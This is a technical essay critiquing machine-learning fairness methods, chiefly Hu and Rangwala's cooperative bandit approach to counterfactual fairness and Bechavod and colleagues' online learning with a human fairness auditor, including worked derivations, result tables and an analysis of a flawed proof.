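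Kusner and colleagues defend treating race as a cause by taking a change of race as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For instance, randomising the names on job applications changes one aspect of race, its perception. Mossé and colleagues develop a related idea more formally, treating race as a high-level description of lower-level attributes and social relations, as "red" is a high-level description of crimson and scarlet. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. Changing an object from crimson to cyan changes its colour from red to blue, and it isn't a problem that the redness can't change without the shade changing too. Likewise, changing a person's race means changing some of the attributes that make it up. The failure of modularity that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point to is therefore what one should expect between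 two levels of description.

This seems a good answer to the claim that causal talk about race makes no sense. It doesn't tell an auditor which attributes to change, and Mossé and colleagues say explicitly that this remains partly a moral question. Suppose a man called Jamal, who studied at Howard University, a historically Black institution, applies for a job. One auditor might change only his name, while another might change both his name and his university, and the hiring system could pass one audit and fail the other. A bank that changes only the race column has also taken a position, because it has treated names, schools and ZIP codes as no part of race.

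## The cooperative bandit experiment and what its numbers show

Hu and Rangwala also built and tested a method for training systems to meet their definition, under which swapping a person's sensitive attribute should barely change the predicted outcomes. The method is a type of contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit problem, a program takes a description of a case (the context) as input, picks one of a few actions and receives a number as its reward. It gets no information about what the other actions would have earned. For example, a news site might use a visitor's profile to choose one headline, then record only whether the visitor clicked on it.

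In the fairness version, the context is a person's features and the actions are the possible predictions, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". Most bandit algorithms estimate how much reward each action would bring and usually take the best one. Hu and Rangwala instead train a policy, a randomised rule that gives each action a probability, because they need to compare two probability distributions.

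### How the algorithm works

The algorithm uses two small neural networks, one for each value of the sensitive attribute. Each has a single hidden layer of 10 to 40 units. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a person from the training data, with features x, sensitive attribute s and true label y.
2. Feed x to both networks. The network for the person's own attribute value gives the distribution π_s(x), and the other gives π_{1−s}(x).
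3. Draw a prediction a at random from π_s(x).
4. Compute the reward, r(a) = [1 if a = y, otherwise 0] − λ KL(π_s(x), π_{1−s}(x)).
5. Update the parameters θ_s of the person's own network, and leave the other network alone: θ_s ← θ_s + α r(a) ∇ log π_s(a | x).

In the last step, ∇ log π_s(a | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make prediction a more likely, and α sets the step size. A positive reward makes the same prediction more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The number λ sets the weight of fairness against accuracy, and Hu and Rangwala tried values from 10 to 100.

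Suppose the men's network approves a man with probability 0.9 and the women's network would approve him with probability 0.7. The KL divergence is 0.116, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 1.16. The men's network then gets a reward of −0.16 for a correct prediction and −1.16 for a wrong one.

Hu and Rangwala include fairness only in the reward, which they see as an advantage because the fairness measure then doesn't have to be differentiable.

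### The penalty cancels out of the average update

The printed update has a problem that Hu and Rangwala do not discuss. The analysis here is original and uses only their formulas for the reward and the update.

Write K for the KL divergence in the reward. K depends on the person and on the two networks, but it is the same whichever prediction the network happens to draw. Averaged over the possible predictions, its contribution to the update (leaving out α) is

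Σ_a π_s(a | x) · (−λK) · ∇ log π_s(a | x) = −λK Σ_a ∇π_s(a | x) = −λK ∇(1) = 0.

The first equality holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The average update therefore contains only the accuracy part, ∇π_s(y | x), which makes the correct label more likely. So each network learns to predict well for its own group, and nothing in the average update moves it towards the other network.

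The man in the example shows how the cancellation works. His network draws "approve" 90% of the time, and the penalty then lowers his log-odds of approval by 0.116α. It draws "refuse" the other 10% of the time, and the penalty then raises them by 1.047α. Weighted by these probabilities, the two effects average to zero.

The remedy is to differentiate the divergence directly and subtract λ∇K from the update. With two possible outcomes, this takes very little computation. For the man in the example, subtracting this term lowers the log-odds by 0.12λ (again in units of α), which moves his approval probability towards 0.7. Tang and Munos (2025) give the general formula in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and treat this exact gradient as the gold standard wherever it is feasible.

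Their paper also suggests a repair that keeps the bandit form. The reward could subtract λ times the log-ratio ln(π_s(a | x)/π_{1−s}(a | x)) for the prediction drawn. This log-ratio is 0.25 if the man's network approves him and −1.10 if it refuses him, and its average is the KL divergence. Subtracting it lowers the reward for approving him and raises the reward for refusing him, so the network becomes less likely to approve him. The supposed advantage of using a non-differentiable fairness measure therefore exists only if the measure varies with the action.

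Tang and Munos describe a closely related mistake in training language models. When a quantity depends on a policy both through the actions drawn and through the quantity's own formula, its gradient has two parts. The bandit update keeps only the part from the drawn actions, which is zero for K. Several open-source projects that use a sampled log-ratio keep only the part from the formula, which also averages to zero. In a test with 100 actions, that version made the KL divergence rise during training, which Tang and Munos think was probably due to random drift of the parameters.

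### What the leftover noise may do

A term that averages to zero can still have a large effect on individual steps. With λ = 100, the penalty adds noise to the example man's log-odds with a standard deviation of about 3.5. That is almost forty times the average pull towards the correct label, which is 0.09 if that label is "approve".

In reinforcement learning, a baseline is an amount subtracted equally from every action's reward. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that baselines can change the course of learning without changing the expected gradient. A high baseline makes most rewards negative, so the policy keeps moving away from the action it just took and takes longer to settle. In some problems, the choice of baseline determines whether learning reaches the best action. These results are for a different update, the natural policy gradient, so they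 may not carry over.

The noise in the cooperative bandits is unusual because it disappears where the two networks agree. This suggests that the networks could wander until they agree, and the simplest way to agree is for both to give everyone the same answer. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports something similar for ordinary training, where gradient noise attracts networks to simpler subnetworks in which some neurons have vanished or become redundant, and more noise strengthens the attraction. If all of the 10 to 40 hidden units stopped responding, the network would give everyone the same answer.

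This is only a conjecture. Hu and Rangwala report that accumulated reward rose steadily on all four of their public data sets, so the penalty can't have outweighed the reward for accuracy for long. They also released their code, which may not match the paper exactly. A run with λ = 0 would help show what the penalty does, but the smallest value they list is 10.

### The convergence claim

Hu and Rangwala say their algorithm "converges linearly to a local minimum". Their theorem bounds the smallest squared gradient over the first T steps by a constant divided by T. In optimisation, linear convergence normally means that the error shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, which is much faster than 1/T. A small gradient also shows only that the objective is nearly flat at that point, which needn't be an optimum.

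The proof also treats every update as if it followed the exact gradient, although each one comes from one random person and one random prediction. Chung and colleagues quote the standard inequality for noisy updates. If J is the expected reward, g the sampled gradient and L a bound on how fast the true gradient can change, then

E[J(θ_{t+1})] − J(θ_t) ≥ (α − Lα²/2) ‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2) Var[g].

The last term has no counterpart in Hu and Rangwala's proof. With a fixed step size, it does not shrink during training, so the bound levels off above zero, and a large λ can raise that level a lot.

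The training curves are also inconclusive. On COMPAS and German, accumulated reward grew in a straight line, so the average reward per step stayed about the same. Those two curves therefore show no sign of learning.

### Results on four public data sets

The tests used four standard data sets:

- Adult has 48,842 records from a US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The sensitive attribute is sex.
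- COMPAS has 11,757 defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending. The sensitive attribute is whether the defendant is Black.
- German has 1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings. The sensitive attribute is sex.
- Health has 147,743 patients, and the task is to predict whether they will spend any days in hospital in the next year. The sensitive attribute is whether they are over 65.

Hu and Rangwala compared their method with four others. The first, logistic regression, has no fairness constraint. The second, a "Rawlsian" bandit, is designed never to favour a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The other two learn a new representation of people that hides the sensitive attribute, either by matching both groups to the same set of prototypes or by training against an adversary trained to predict the attribute.

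The experiment reports accuracy, "discrimination" and "consistency". Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Discrimination is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, so it measures departure from demographic parity. Consistency measures how closely a person's prediction matches those of the most similar people in the data, with a maximum of 1. None of these scores directly measures the attribute-swap condition.

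Each method has settings to choose, and the cooperative bandits had forty combinations of λ and network size. One selection rule picked the model with the lowest discrimination on validation data, and the other picked the model with the highest "delta", which is accuracy minus discrimination. The table rows marked "constant" show what a classifier that gives everyone the more common label would score on the same test data. Their accuracies follow from the results for the separate networks, discussed below.

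| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Discrimination | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.8387 | 0.1873 | 0.8307 |
| Adult | Bandits, by discrimination | 0.7544 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
| Adult | Bandits, by delta | 0.8165 | 0.0077 | 0.8341 |
| Adult | Constant | 0.7543 | 0 | 1 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.6878 | 0.2859 | 0.7493 |
| COMPAS | Bandits, by discrimination | 0.4768 | 0.0031 | 0.9960 |
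| COMPAS | Bandits, by delta | 0.6254 | 0.0145 | 0.7272 |
| COMPAS | Constant | 0.5251 | 0 | 1 |
| German | Logistic regression | 0.7700 | 0.0759 | 0.6590 |
| German | Bandits, by discrimination | 0.6950 | 0.0282 | 0.9840 |
| German | Bandits, by delta | 0.7000 | 0.0423 | 0.9810 |
| German | Constant | 0.6850 | 0 | 1 |
| Health | Logistic regression | 0.8786 | 0.0119 | 0.9883 |
| Health | Bandits, by discrimination | 0.8785 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
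| Health | Bandits, by delta | 0.8790 | 0.0021 | 0.9956 |
| Health | Constant | 0.8785 | 0 | 1 |

With selection by discrimination, the fairness scores look almost perfect, but the bandits are about as accurate as a system that has learned almost nothing. On Adult, their accuracy is 0.0001 higher than the constant rule's, a difference of about one person in a test set of roughly 7,300, and on COMPAS it is worse than a coin toss.

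Published class shares lead to the same conclusion. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports ratios that imply the more common label covers 75.2% of Adult, 54.5% of COMPAS and 70.0% of German. The COMPAS share comes from a smaller, cleaned version of the data, which may be why it differs from the test set's 52.5%.

Because constant predictors are trivially fair, Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, also report balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, and it is 50% for any constant predictor. Their fair decision tree for the German dataset is 72% accurate and perfectly fair when sex changes, but its balanced accuracy is only 52.5%, close to a constant predictor's. Hu and Rangwala do not report balanced accuracy.

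### A network that gives everyone the same answer

Hu and Rangwala also tested each of the two networks from the discrimination-selected models alone, having it make the predictions for everyone. On Adult, COMPAS and German, the network for attribute value 1 got a perfect discrimination of 0.0000 and consistency of 1.0000, as a constant predictor would. On Health, the other network got the same scores.

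The accuracy of a constant predictor is the share of people who have the label it predicts. On COMPAS this share was 0.4749, so the network was predicting the less common label for everyone. Always predicting the other label would have been 52.5% accurate. If the labels in this data set are split as in the published version, the network predicted that every defendant would reoffend.

The discrimination scores for the different arrangements of the networks also reveal how many decisions an attribute swap would change.

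| Who gets which network | Adult | COMPAS | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets network 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0028 |
| Everyone gets network 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Each group gets its own | 0.0002 | 0.0031 | 0.0282 |
| Each group gets the other's | 0.0021 | 0.0050 | 0.0310 |

On the German data set, network 0 serves men and network 1 serves women, and network 1 gives every woman the same decision. The gap of 0.0282 between the groups must therefore be the share of men to whom network 0 gives a different decision. These are exactly the men whose decision would change if their recorded sex changed. When the networks are swapped, the gap of 0.0310 is the corresponding share of women. If this reading is right, the difference between the two shares should equal the gap when network 0 serves everyone. It does on all three data sets; for German, 0.0310 − 0.0282 = 0.0028.

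So an attribute swap would change about 3% of decisions on German, at most 0.5% on COMPAS and at most 0.2% on Adult. These models come close to satisfying the definition, at least for final decisions, because they give almost everyone the same decision. Hu and Rangwala conclude from the similar scores that a user could keep just one of the two networks, and that either would do, but on three of the four data sets network 1 is a constant predictor.

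The selection rule may explain this better than the penalty does. A constant predictor has zero discrimination, the lowest possible value, so if any of the forty combinations produces one, the rule will select it over every useful model. Other methods collapsed under the same rule. The adversarial method scored exactly like a constant predictor on German and Health, and the prototype method did so on Health and nearly did on Adult.

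### The more accurate models

The method does much better under selection by delta. On Adult, the bandits cut the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 18.7 percentage points under logistic regression to 0.8, and lost 2.2 points of accuracy. They were 6 points more accurate than a constant predictor. The adversarial method was more accurate, at 0.8327, but left a gap of 4.7 points. On COMPAS, the bandits reduced the gap from 28.6 points to 1.5 and lost 6.2 points of accuracy.

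The results are much weaker on the other two data sets, German and Health, where a constant predictor has a higher delta on the test data than the chosen bandit model (0.6850 against 0.6577 on German, and 0.8785 against 0.8769 on Health). On Health, there is little room for any method to improve on the constant predictor, since even logistic regression beats it by only 0.0001.

The gains on Adult and COMPAS are in demographic parity, which the method was not designed to achieve. Consistency was almost the same as for logistic regression on Adult and lower on COMPAS, and Hu and Rangwala acknowledge that these models do not achieve individual fairness. A small gap between groups also does not show that the attribute-swap condition holds.

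It is also puzzling that the gap fell so far if the penalty has no average effect. The released program may differ from the printed update, or selecting by delta, which favours small gaps, may have picked out lucky runs from forty noisy ones. A model that rarely predicts a high income could also have a small gap and fairly good accuracy, because most people in Adult have low incomes. Hu and Rangwala do not report how often their models predicted a high income, which would help to decide between these explanations.

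### Predicting grades at a university

Hu and Rangwala also applied the method to ten years of records from five majors at George Mason University. For each course, a model used a student's earlier grades to predict whether the student would get below 3.0. They ran the study once with gender as the sensitive attribute and once with race (African-American or not). In both cases, they selected models by discrimination. The table shows their results averaged over the five majors.

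| Method | Accuracy, gender | Discrimination, gender | Accuracy, race | Discrimination, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.727 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial representation | 0.707 | 0.016 | 0.712 | 0.040 |
| Cooperative bandits | 0.676 | 0.021 | 0.689 | 0.035 |

The bandits reduced discrimination about as much as the adversarial method, but were less accurate in nine of the ten comparisons. In civil engineering, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the difference in accuracy was nearly 12 points. Some of the models may again be close to constant, such as the psychology model for race, which has a consistency of 0.9993. Judging how much these models learned would require the share of students below 3.0 in each course.

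### A similarity measure returns in the scoring

The consistency score compares people with one another, so it needs a measure of similarity. In the notation of *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey that traces the score to Zemel and colleagues (2013), it is roughly

1 − (1/n) Σ_i | ŷ_i − (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ kNN(i)} ŷ_j |,

where ŷ_i is the prediction for person i and kNN(i) is the set of the k people most similar to them. If a system approves someone and refuses two of their five nearest neighbours, that person contributes a difference of 0.4.

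Hu and Rangwala find the neighbours with Gower similarity, which scores each feature between 0 and 1 and takes the average. For a numerical feature, the score is 1 minus the gap between the two people's values as a fraction of the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Every feature gets the same weight, so on Adult a different occupation counts as much as the age gap between the youngest and the oldest person. Their training method uses no similarity metric, but their evidence for individual fairness relies on this one, and they don't defend it as a measure of who deserves similar treatment.

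Consistency scores from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers choose the neighbours in different ways. According to the 2023 survey, the original version used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between features. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* uses Euclidean distance and five neighbours. AIF360, a widely used toolkit for measuring bias, also uses five by default. Hu and Rangwala do not say how many neighbours they used.

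Averaging can also hide differences, because gaps between a person and their neighbours can cancel out, as Zhao and Ng (2026) note in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*. For example, someone with an approval probability of 0.5 contributes no inconsistency if their four neighbours have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. This can't happen with yes/no decisions, since every neighbour who differs from the person then differs in the same direction. Zhao and Ng also point out that a person's score can change when the comparison group changes, even if the system's prediction for that person stays the same.

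Zhao and Ng use a similar measure in training. They add a penalty to the loss equal to the average squared gap between each person's prediction and a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. This penalty is differentiable, so it affects the gradient directly, unlike the penalty in the printed bandit update. But someone has to define who counts as a neighbour before training starts.

*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies how much neighbour-based scores depend on small errors in the data. If no record moves by more than ε, a person keeps the same neighbours whenever the nearest non-neighbour is more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour. Maity then added random noise to the features while holding a logistic regression's predictions fixed, and compared each person's ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. At the highest noise level, only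 76.5% of people in Adult and 51.5% in COMPAS kept exactly the same neighbours. Individual scores changed by an average of only 0.002 in Adult and 0.004 in COMPAS, because the new neighbours had mostly received similar predictions.

Small measurement errors are therefore unlikely to explain large differences in consistency, such as the one between 0.83 and 0.9999 on Adult. The experiment didn't test switching from Euclidean distance to Gower similarity or using a different number of neighbours. Either could change the scores much more, although a constant predictor's consistency would stay at exactly 1.

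## An auditor who points to unfairly treated pairs

Hu and Rangwala's method never compares two different people. Without a written metric, someone has to judge pairs of people to find out whether similar people get similar treatment. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018), Gillen, Jung and colleagues gave this job to an auditor, such as a regulator, who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't state a formula for it. Bechavod and colleagues later made the auditor's task easier and dropped most of the assumptions about how the auditor judges similarity.

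### Reporting every violation

In the basic model of Gillen and colleagues, k people arrive in each round and the system selects one of them, for example to receive a loan. It gives each person a probability of selection. The auditor then lists every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance d between the two people, without saying by how much.

They assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance, which has the form

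d(x, y) = ‖Ax − Ay‖.

The distance between two people is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their feature lists after each list is multiplied by a fixed matrix A. In the simplest case, A gives each feature a weight. If $1,000 of income counts for 0.01 and a year of repayment history counts for 0.02, two applicants who differ by $3,000 in income and two years of repayment history are √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 apart. The auditor applies these weights without being able to state them, so the learning algorithm has to work them out.

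The Mahalanobis assumption helps because the squared distance is a linear function of the entries of one matrix, AᵀA. Every complaint gives information about the same few unknown numbers, which also determine the distances between people who arrive later. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the distance for each pair and chooses the most profitable probabilities that those estimates allow. If the auditor lists a pair, the estimate for it was too large. If a pair's probabilities differ by the full estimated distance and the auditor doesn't list it, the estimate was not too large, provided that the auditor reports every violation.

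With m features, violations larger than ε occur in at most a constant times k²m² log(m/ε) rounds, however long the system runs. This strong guarantee depends on strong assumptions. A Mahalanobis distance depends only on the differences between people's features, so the tenth year of job experience must count as much as the second. Gillen and colleagues also assume that the expected profit from selecting a person is a linear function of that person's features. These assumptions made one NIPS (2018) reviewer of *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* doubt that the work would be useful in practice in the near future. Another reviewer asked for a realistic example of a regulator giving this kind of feedback.

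Bechavod and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their d only has to be non-negative and symmetric, and it may change between rounds. The system can use any set of prediction rules, not only linear ones. The auditor names one violation per round, even if there are several, and may ignore gaps that exceed d by less than a tolerance.

Their model requires more information about outcomes than that of Gillen and colleagues, in which the learner receives only the result for the person it selected. Here it receives the true outcome for everyone in the round, including whether the people it refused would have repaid.

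### Rounds and regret

Both models belong to online learning, in which a system makes real predictions while it is still learning. A round in the model of Bechavod and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The learner commits to a policy π, which is a random mixture of rules from a fixed set H. For a person x, π(x) is the probability of a favourable prediction.
2. A group of k people arrives, and the policy gives each of them a probability.
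3. The auditor names one pair for which π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α, where α is the auditor's tolerance, or reports that there is no such pair.
4. The learner sees the true outcomes and the auditor's report, and updates its policy.

The standard measure of success in online learning is regret, which here is the learner's expected number of mistakes over all T rounds minus the number that the best single fair policy would have made. A policy counts as fair if it would have kept every gap within d + α − ε in every round, where ε is a small margin that the learner chooses. This limit is slightly stricter than the auditor's. If the learner makes 1,300 mistakes and the best fair policy would have made 1,200, the regret is 100.

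Regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the number of extra mistakes per round shrinks towards zero. The number of rounds with a violation should also grow more slowly than T. Achieving both goals is difficult, although each is easy alone. A constant predictor never violates fairness, and an ordinary online learner that ignores the auditor gets low regret. The guarantees must also hold for any sequence of people, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the policy.

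The auditor compares people only within a round. Gillen and colleagues give two reasons for this restriction. A system should be free to improve without being tied to choices it made before it had any feedback, and no algorithm can achieve both goals if the constraints also apply across rounds. But the restriction leaves a large gap in the protection, because a bank can refuse an applicant in one round and approve an identical one in the next without committing a violation. With two applicants per round, the auditor compares each person with only one other.

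### Turning a complaint into training examples

Bechavod and colleagues combine mistakes and complaints into one loss. If the auditor reports that x scored too far above x′, the loss for that round is

(expected mistakes) + C(π(x) − π(x′)),

leaving out a constant that is the same for every policy. If there is no complaint, the loss is just the expected mistakes. The number C sets how heavily a complaint counts.

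The distance d doesn't appear in this loss because the learner doesn't know it. The loss penalizes the whole gap between the two people, including the part the auditor would accept. This still works because the learner only needs to do well relative to fair policies, and d cancels in the comparison.

The auditor regards the applicants with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 as 0.05 apart. If α = 0.12, the auditor reports the pair, because the gap of 0.2 exceeds 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. With ε = 0.1, a fair policy would keep the gap to at most 0.05 + (0.12 − 0.1) = 0.07, which is at least 0.13 less than the learner's gap. With C = 30, the learner's penalty is at least 3.9 higher. The round has only two people, so the learner makes at most two fewer mistakes than the fair policy, and its combined loss is still at least 1.9 higher.

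The same argument works for any d, because a reported gap is above d + α and a fair policy's gap is at most d + α − ε, so the two differ by more than ε. Choosing C ≥ (k + 1)/ε then ensures that each violation makes the learner's combined loss at least 1 higher than every fair policy's. The distance d can vary between rounds and violate the triangle inequality because the argument never uses one pair's distance to infer another's.

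The next step turns the combined loss into an ordinary classification problem. For each reported pair, the learner adds C copies of the higher-scored person to its data with the label 0 ("will not repay"), and C copies of the lower-scored person with the label 1 ("will repay"). With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, this means 30 copies of each, so the round grows from 2 examples to 62. The expected number of mistakes on the copies is

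30π(x) + 30(1 − π(x′)) = 30(π(x) − π(x′)) + 30.

This is the penalty plus 30, and the extra 30 is the same for every policy. For the applicants at 0.9 and 0.7, the copies produce 27 + 9 = 36 expected mistakes. A policy that gave both applicants 0.8 would produce 24 + 6 = 30. If the auditor reports no violation, the learner adds 30 copies of an arbitrary person with each label. These add 30 expected mistakes under any policy, so they change only the size of the batch.

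Any online algorithm for ordinary classification can now learn from the auditor without modification. The penalty in Hu and Rangwala's printed update cancels out on average, but this one can't, because it is counted as mistakes about particular people. The added labels serve to push one score down and the other up, and they don't indicate who will repay.

The auditor's objections also don't indicate how far to close the gap between two scores. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who objects to scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The learner has no information about whether the auditor would also have objected to a smaller gap between the same two people. It has 30 copies of each person, which pull the two scores together or even past each other, but only one true label for each person.

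### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The simplest algorithm to use with this reduction is exponential weights. It starts with equal weight on every rule in H. After each round it multiplies each rule's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with that rule's loss, and it uses the weights as the probabilities in its mixture. Bechavod and colleagues state that the regret and the number of rounds with a violation are then each at most

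(C + k)√(T ln|H|),

where |H| is the number of rules. The bound on violations also needs an assumption that the next part of this section examines.

The table evaluates the formula for 1,000 rules, with C set to (k + 1)/ε. The bound on violations guarantees nothing until it falls below the number of rounds, and the last column shows how many rounds that takes.

| People per round | ε | C | Bound for 10,000 rounds | Bound for 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds until the bound is informative |
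|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 8,400 | 84,000 | 7,100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 110 | 31,500 | 315,000 | 99,500 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 79,400 | 794,000 | 630,000 |

In the first row, the guarantee after 10,000 rounds is nearly empty, since it allows violations in 84% of them. After a million rounds, it allows violations in 8.4%. Reducing this to 1% would take about 71 million rounds, with an auditor checking every one. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the benchmark less strict, so the learner competes with more policies, but it multiplies the number of rounds needed by almost 90. Going from a thousand rules to a million raises the bound by only about 41%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|.

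The constant in the formula also seems too small, since the general theorem in the paper's appendix gives one twice as large. The combined loss also has a range of 2C + k rather than C + k, because a policy can score the two people in the opposite order and turn the penalty into a bonus. Correcting for both makes the figures in the first row nearly four times as large, and the guarantee is then vacuous for about 106,000 rounds. A tighter analysis of exponential weights would undo some of this increase. The growth with √T is more reliable than the particular numbers.

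Exponential weights also has to compute the loss of every rule in every round, which is impractical when H is large. For a large H, Bechavod and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly solves an ordinary classification problem on the past data plus random noise. It requires a small set of people such that any two rules in H disagree on at least one of them. Their stated bounds for this algorithm also grow with √T, under the same assumption about violations.

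### The error in the proof

The first version of the paper claimed that low regret on the combined loss is enough to limit violations. A November 2020 talk on the work of Bechavod and colleagues also presented the bound without further conditions. The 2022 version of the paper acknowledges an error in the proof.

However, regret can be negative. The learner may change its policy in every round and doesn't have to be fair, so it can make fewer mistakes than the best fair policy. In the combined loss, these accuracy gains can offset fairness violations. Bechavod points out that if complaints carry too little weight, an algorithm can have low combined regret and still violate fairness in every round.

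The corrected theorem is

(rounds with a violation) ≤ (regret on the combined loss) − R.

R is the number of mistakes the learner makes in the rounds without a violation, minus the number made by the fair policy that does best in those rounds. (The paper's text describes R as covering the rounds with a complaint, but the formula and the proof use the rounds without one.) If R is very negative, the theorem allows many violations. Bechavod and colleagues therefore assume R ≥ 0, meaning that the learner is no more accurate than the best fair policy in the rounds without a violation.

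They expect R not to be too negative in two situations. The first is when the auditor's judgments fit well with accurate prediction, so that some fair policy makes very few mistakes. The second is when the rounds resemble one another, for example because people come from one population and k is large. A policy that is fair in one round will then probably be fair in the others.

A small original example shows that the assumption can fail even when applicants are random draws from one population. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and the bank can mix three rules: a scoring rule that predicts everyone correctly, a rule that approves everyone, and a rule that refuses everyone. One tenth of applicants belong to a group that always repays, and another tenth to a group that never does. The auditor sees no relevant difference between these two groups, and accepts any gap between two applicants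 unless one comes from each group.

With two applicants per round, 2% of rounds include one from each of these groups. In those rounds the scoring rule incurs a penalty of 30, which averages to 0.6 per round overall. Approving everyone avoids the penalty but makes an average of one mistake per round. The scoring rule has the lower combined loss, so the learner settles on it and violates fairness in 2% of rounds forever. The published bound implies that this share should fall to zero.

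More applicants per round would fix this case. With ten, the two groups appear together in 41% of rounds and C rises to 110, so the average penalty is about 45 per round, compared with five mistakes saved. This fits the paper's remark that a large k helps. But smaller groups would appear together less often, so the problem could return.

A more general remedy is to raise C. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, prove for a closely related loss that

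Cε × (rounds with a violation) + (regret) ≤ (regret on the combined loss).

The learner can make at most k fewer mistakes per round than the fair policy, so regret is never below −kT. The number of rounds with a violation is therefore at most the sum of the combined regret and kT, divided by Cε, with no assumption about R.

Removing the assumption in this way reduces accuracy. For a million rounds with k = 2, ε = 0.1, 1,000 rules and the published constant, setting C = 30 guarantees only that violations occur in at most 695,000 rounds. Raising C to 300 lowers that limit to 93,000 but raises the bound on regret from 84,000 extra mistakes to 794,000, out of two million predictions.

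The best choice of C depends on how strict the auditor is, which is unknown in advance. Bechavod therefore adjusts the weight during the run. It starts at zero, rises when the auditor complains and drifts down otherwise. This gives regret that grows with √T and violations that grow with T^(3/4), without assuming R ≥ 0. According to the same paper, the earlier approach with a suitably large number of copies gives T^(7/9) for both. Both quantities can therefore grow more slowly than T, as originally claimed, but without the assumption, the proven rate for violations is worse than √T.

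### From past rounds to new people

A bank may want to stop learning and use one fixed policy. Bechavod and colleagues consider the averaged policy, which gives each person the average of the probabilities from all T policies used so far. They assume that applicants are independent draws from one population, and again that R ≥ 0. They bound how often the averaged policy would treat a random pair of new applicants unfairly.

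Averaging makes this harder because the average of several policies can violate fairness for more pairs than any one of them does. Suppose one policy gives a pair of applicants scores that differ by 1, and another policy does the same to a different pair. If each policy gives equal scores to the pair that the other scores differently, their average has a gap of 0.5 for both pairs. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the distance between the applicants in each pair is zero, the average violates fairness for both pairs, although each policy did so for only one. With thousands of policies, the violations could spread over nearly every pair.

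The solution is to allow a little more slack. If the averaged policy's gap for some pair exceeds d + α by more than q/T, at least q of the T policies must have violated fairness for that pair. Few pairs can have been in violation that often if there were few violations in total. For any whole number q up to T, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of random pairs whose gap exceeds d + α + q/T is at most

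(1/q) × (regret on the combined loss + √(2T ln(2/δ))).

A larger q gives a smaller share of bad pairs but more slack. The natural compromise is to choose q so that both equal the same value, λ. The gap then exceeds d + α by more than λ for at most a share λ of pairs. Since λ shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. With the settings in the first row of the table and δ = 0.05, λ is about 0.29 after a million rounds, and reaching 0.1 takes about 75 million.

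The assumption about R matters here too. In the example with the perfect scoring rule, the averaged policy approaches that rule and treats 2% of random pairs unfairly, no matter how long training continues.

Rothblum and Yona had obtained a similar rate for a learner that knows the metric. They call a predictor approximately metric-fair if only a small share of random pairs have a gap in predictions above d plus a small slack. Their theorem describes how well fairness on a training sample carries over to the population. Keeping both the extra slack and the extra share of bad pairs to at most λ requires a sample size that grows as 1/λ⁴, the same fourth-root relationship.

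They relaxed the original condition for two reasons. A classifier can be perfectly fair on its training data and still discriminate against a small group that doesn't appear in it. Requiring perfect fairness for the whole population can also make an easy problem intractable. To show this, they constructed a metric under which everyone has a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite outcome. A perfectly fair predictor must treat the two alike, so it is wrong half the time. They then constructed a second metric that allows perfect accuracy. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. An efficient learner that must never be unfair therefore has to act as if the hidden counterparts exist, and does little better than guessing even when they don't.

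Matching this rate without the metric is the most impressive part of Bechavod and colleagues' result, because their learner has much less information. Someone who knows d can test every possible policy on every pair in the data. The auditor comments only on the policy in use, names at most one pair, and doesn't say how bad the violation is. However, Rothblum and Yona's theorem doesn't need an assumption like R ≥ 0, and it covers every policy in the class at once instead of a single average.

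Neither guarantee protects any particular person, because both allow a small share of pairs to be treated unfairly, and those pairs may all involve the same people. If 10% of pairs can be treated unfairly, about 5% of the population could be treated unfairly relative to everyone else. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that individuals and small groups may still face discrimination, although any group much larger than the permitted share gets some protection on average. This weakens the main advantage that individual fairness was supposed to have over group standards.

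### The metric in the auditor's head

This approach still relies on the metric d, since the definitions of a violation and of the best fair policy both refer to it. But the metric stays in the auditor's head, and nobody has to write a formula, give a numerical distance or be consistent from one day to the next. Bechavod and Roth argue that models of human auditors should assume as little as possible, since people's judgments may not even form a metric.

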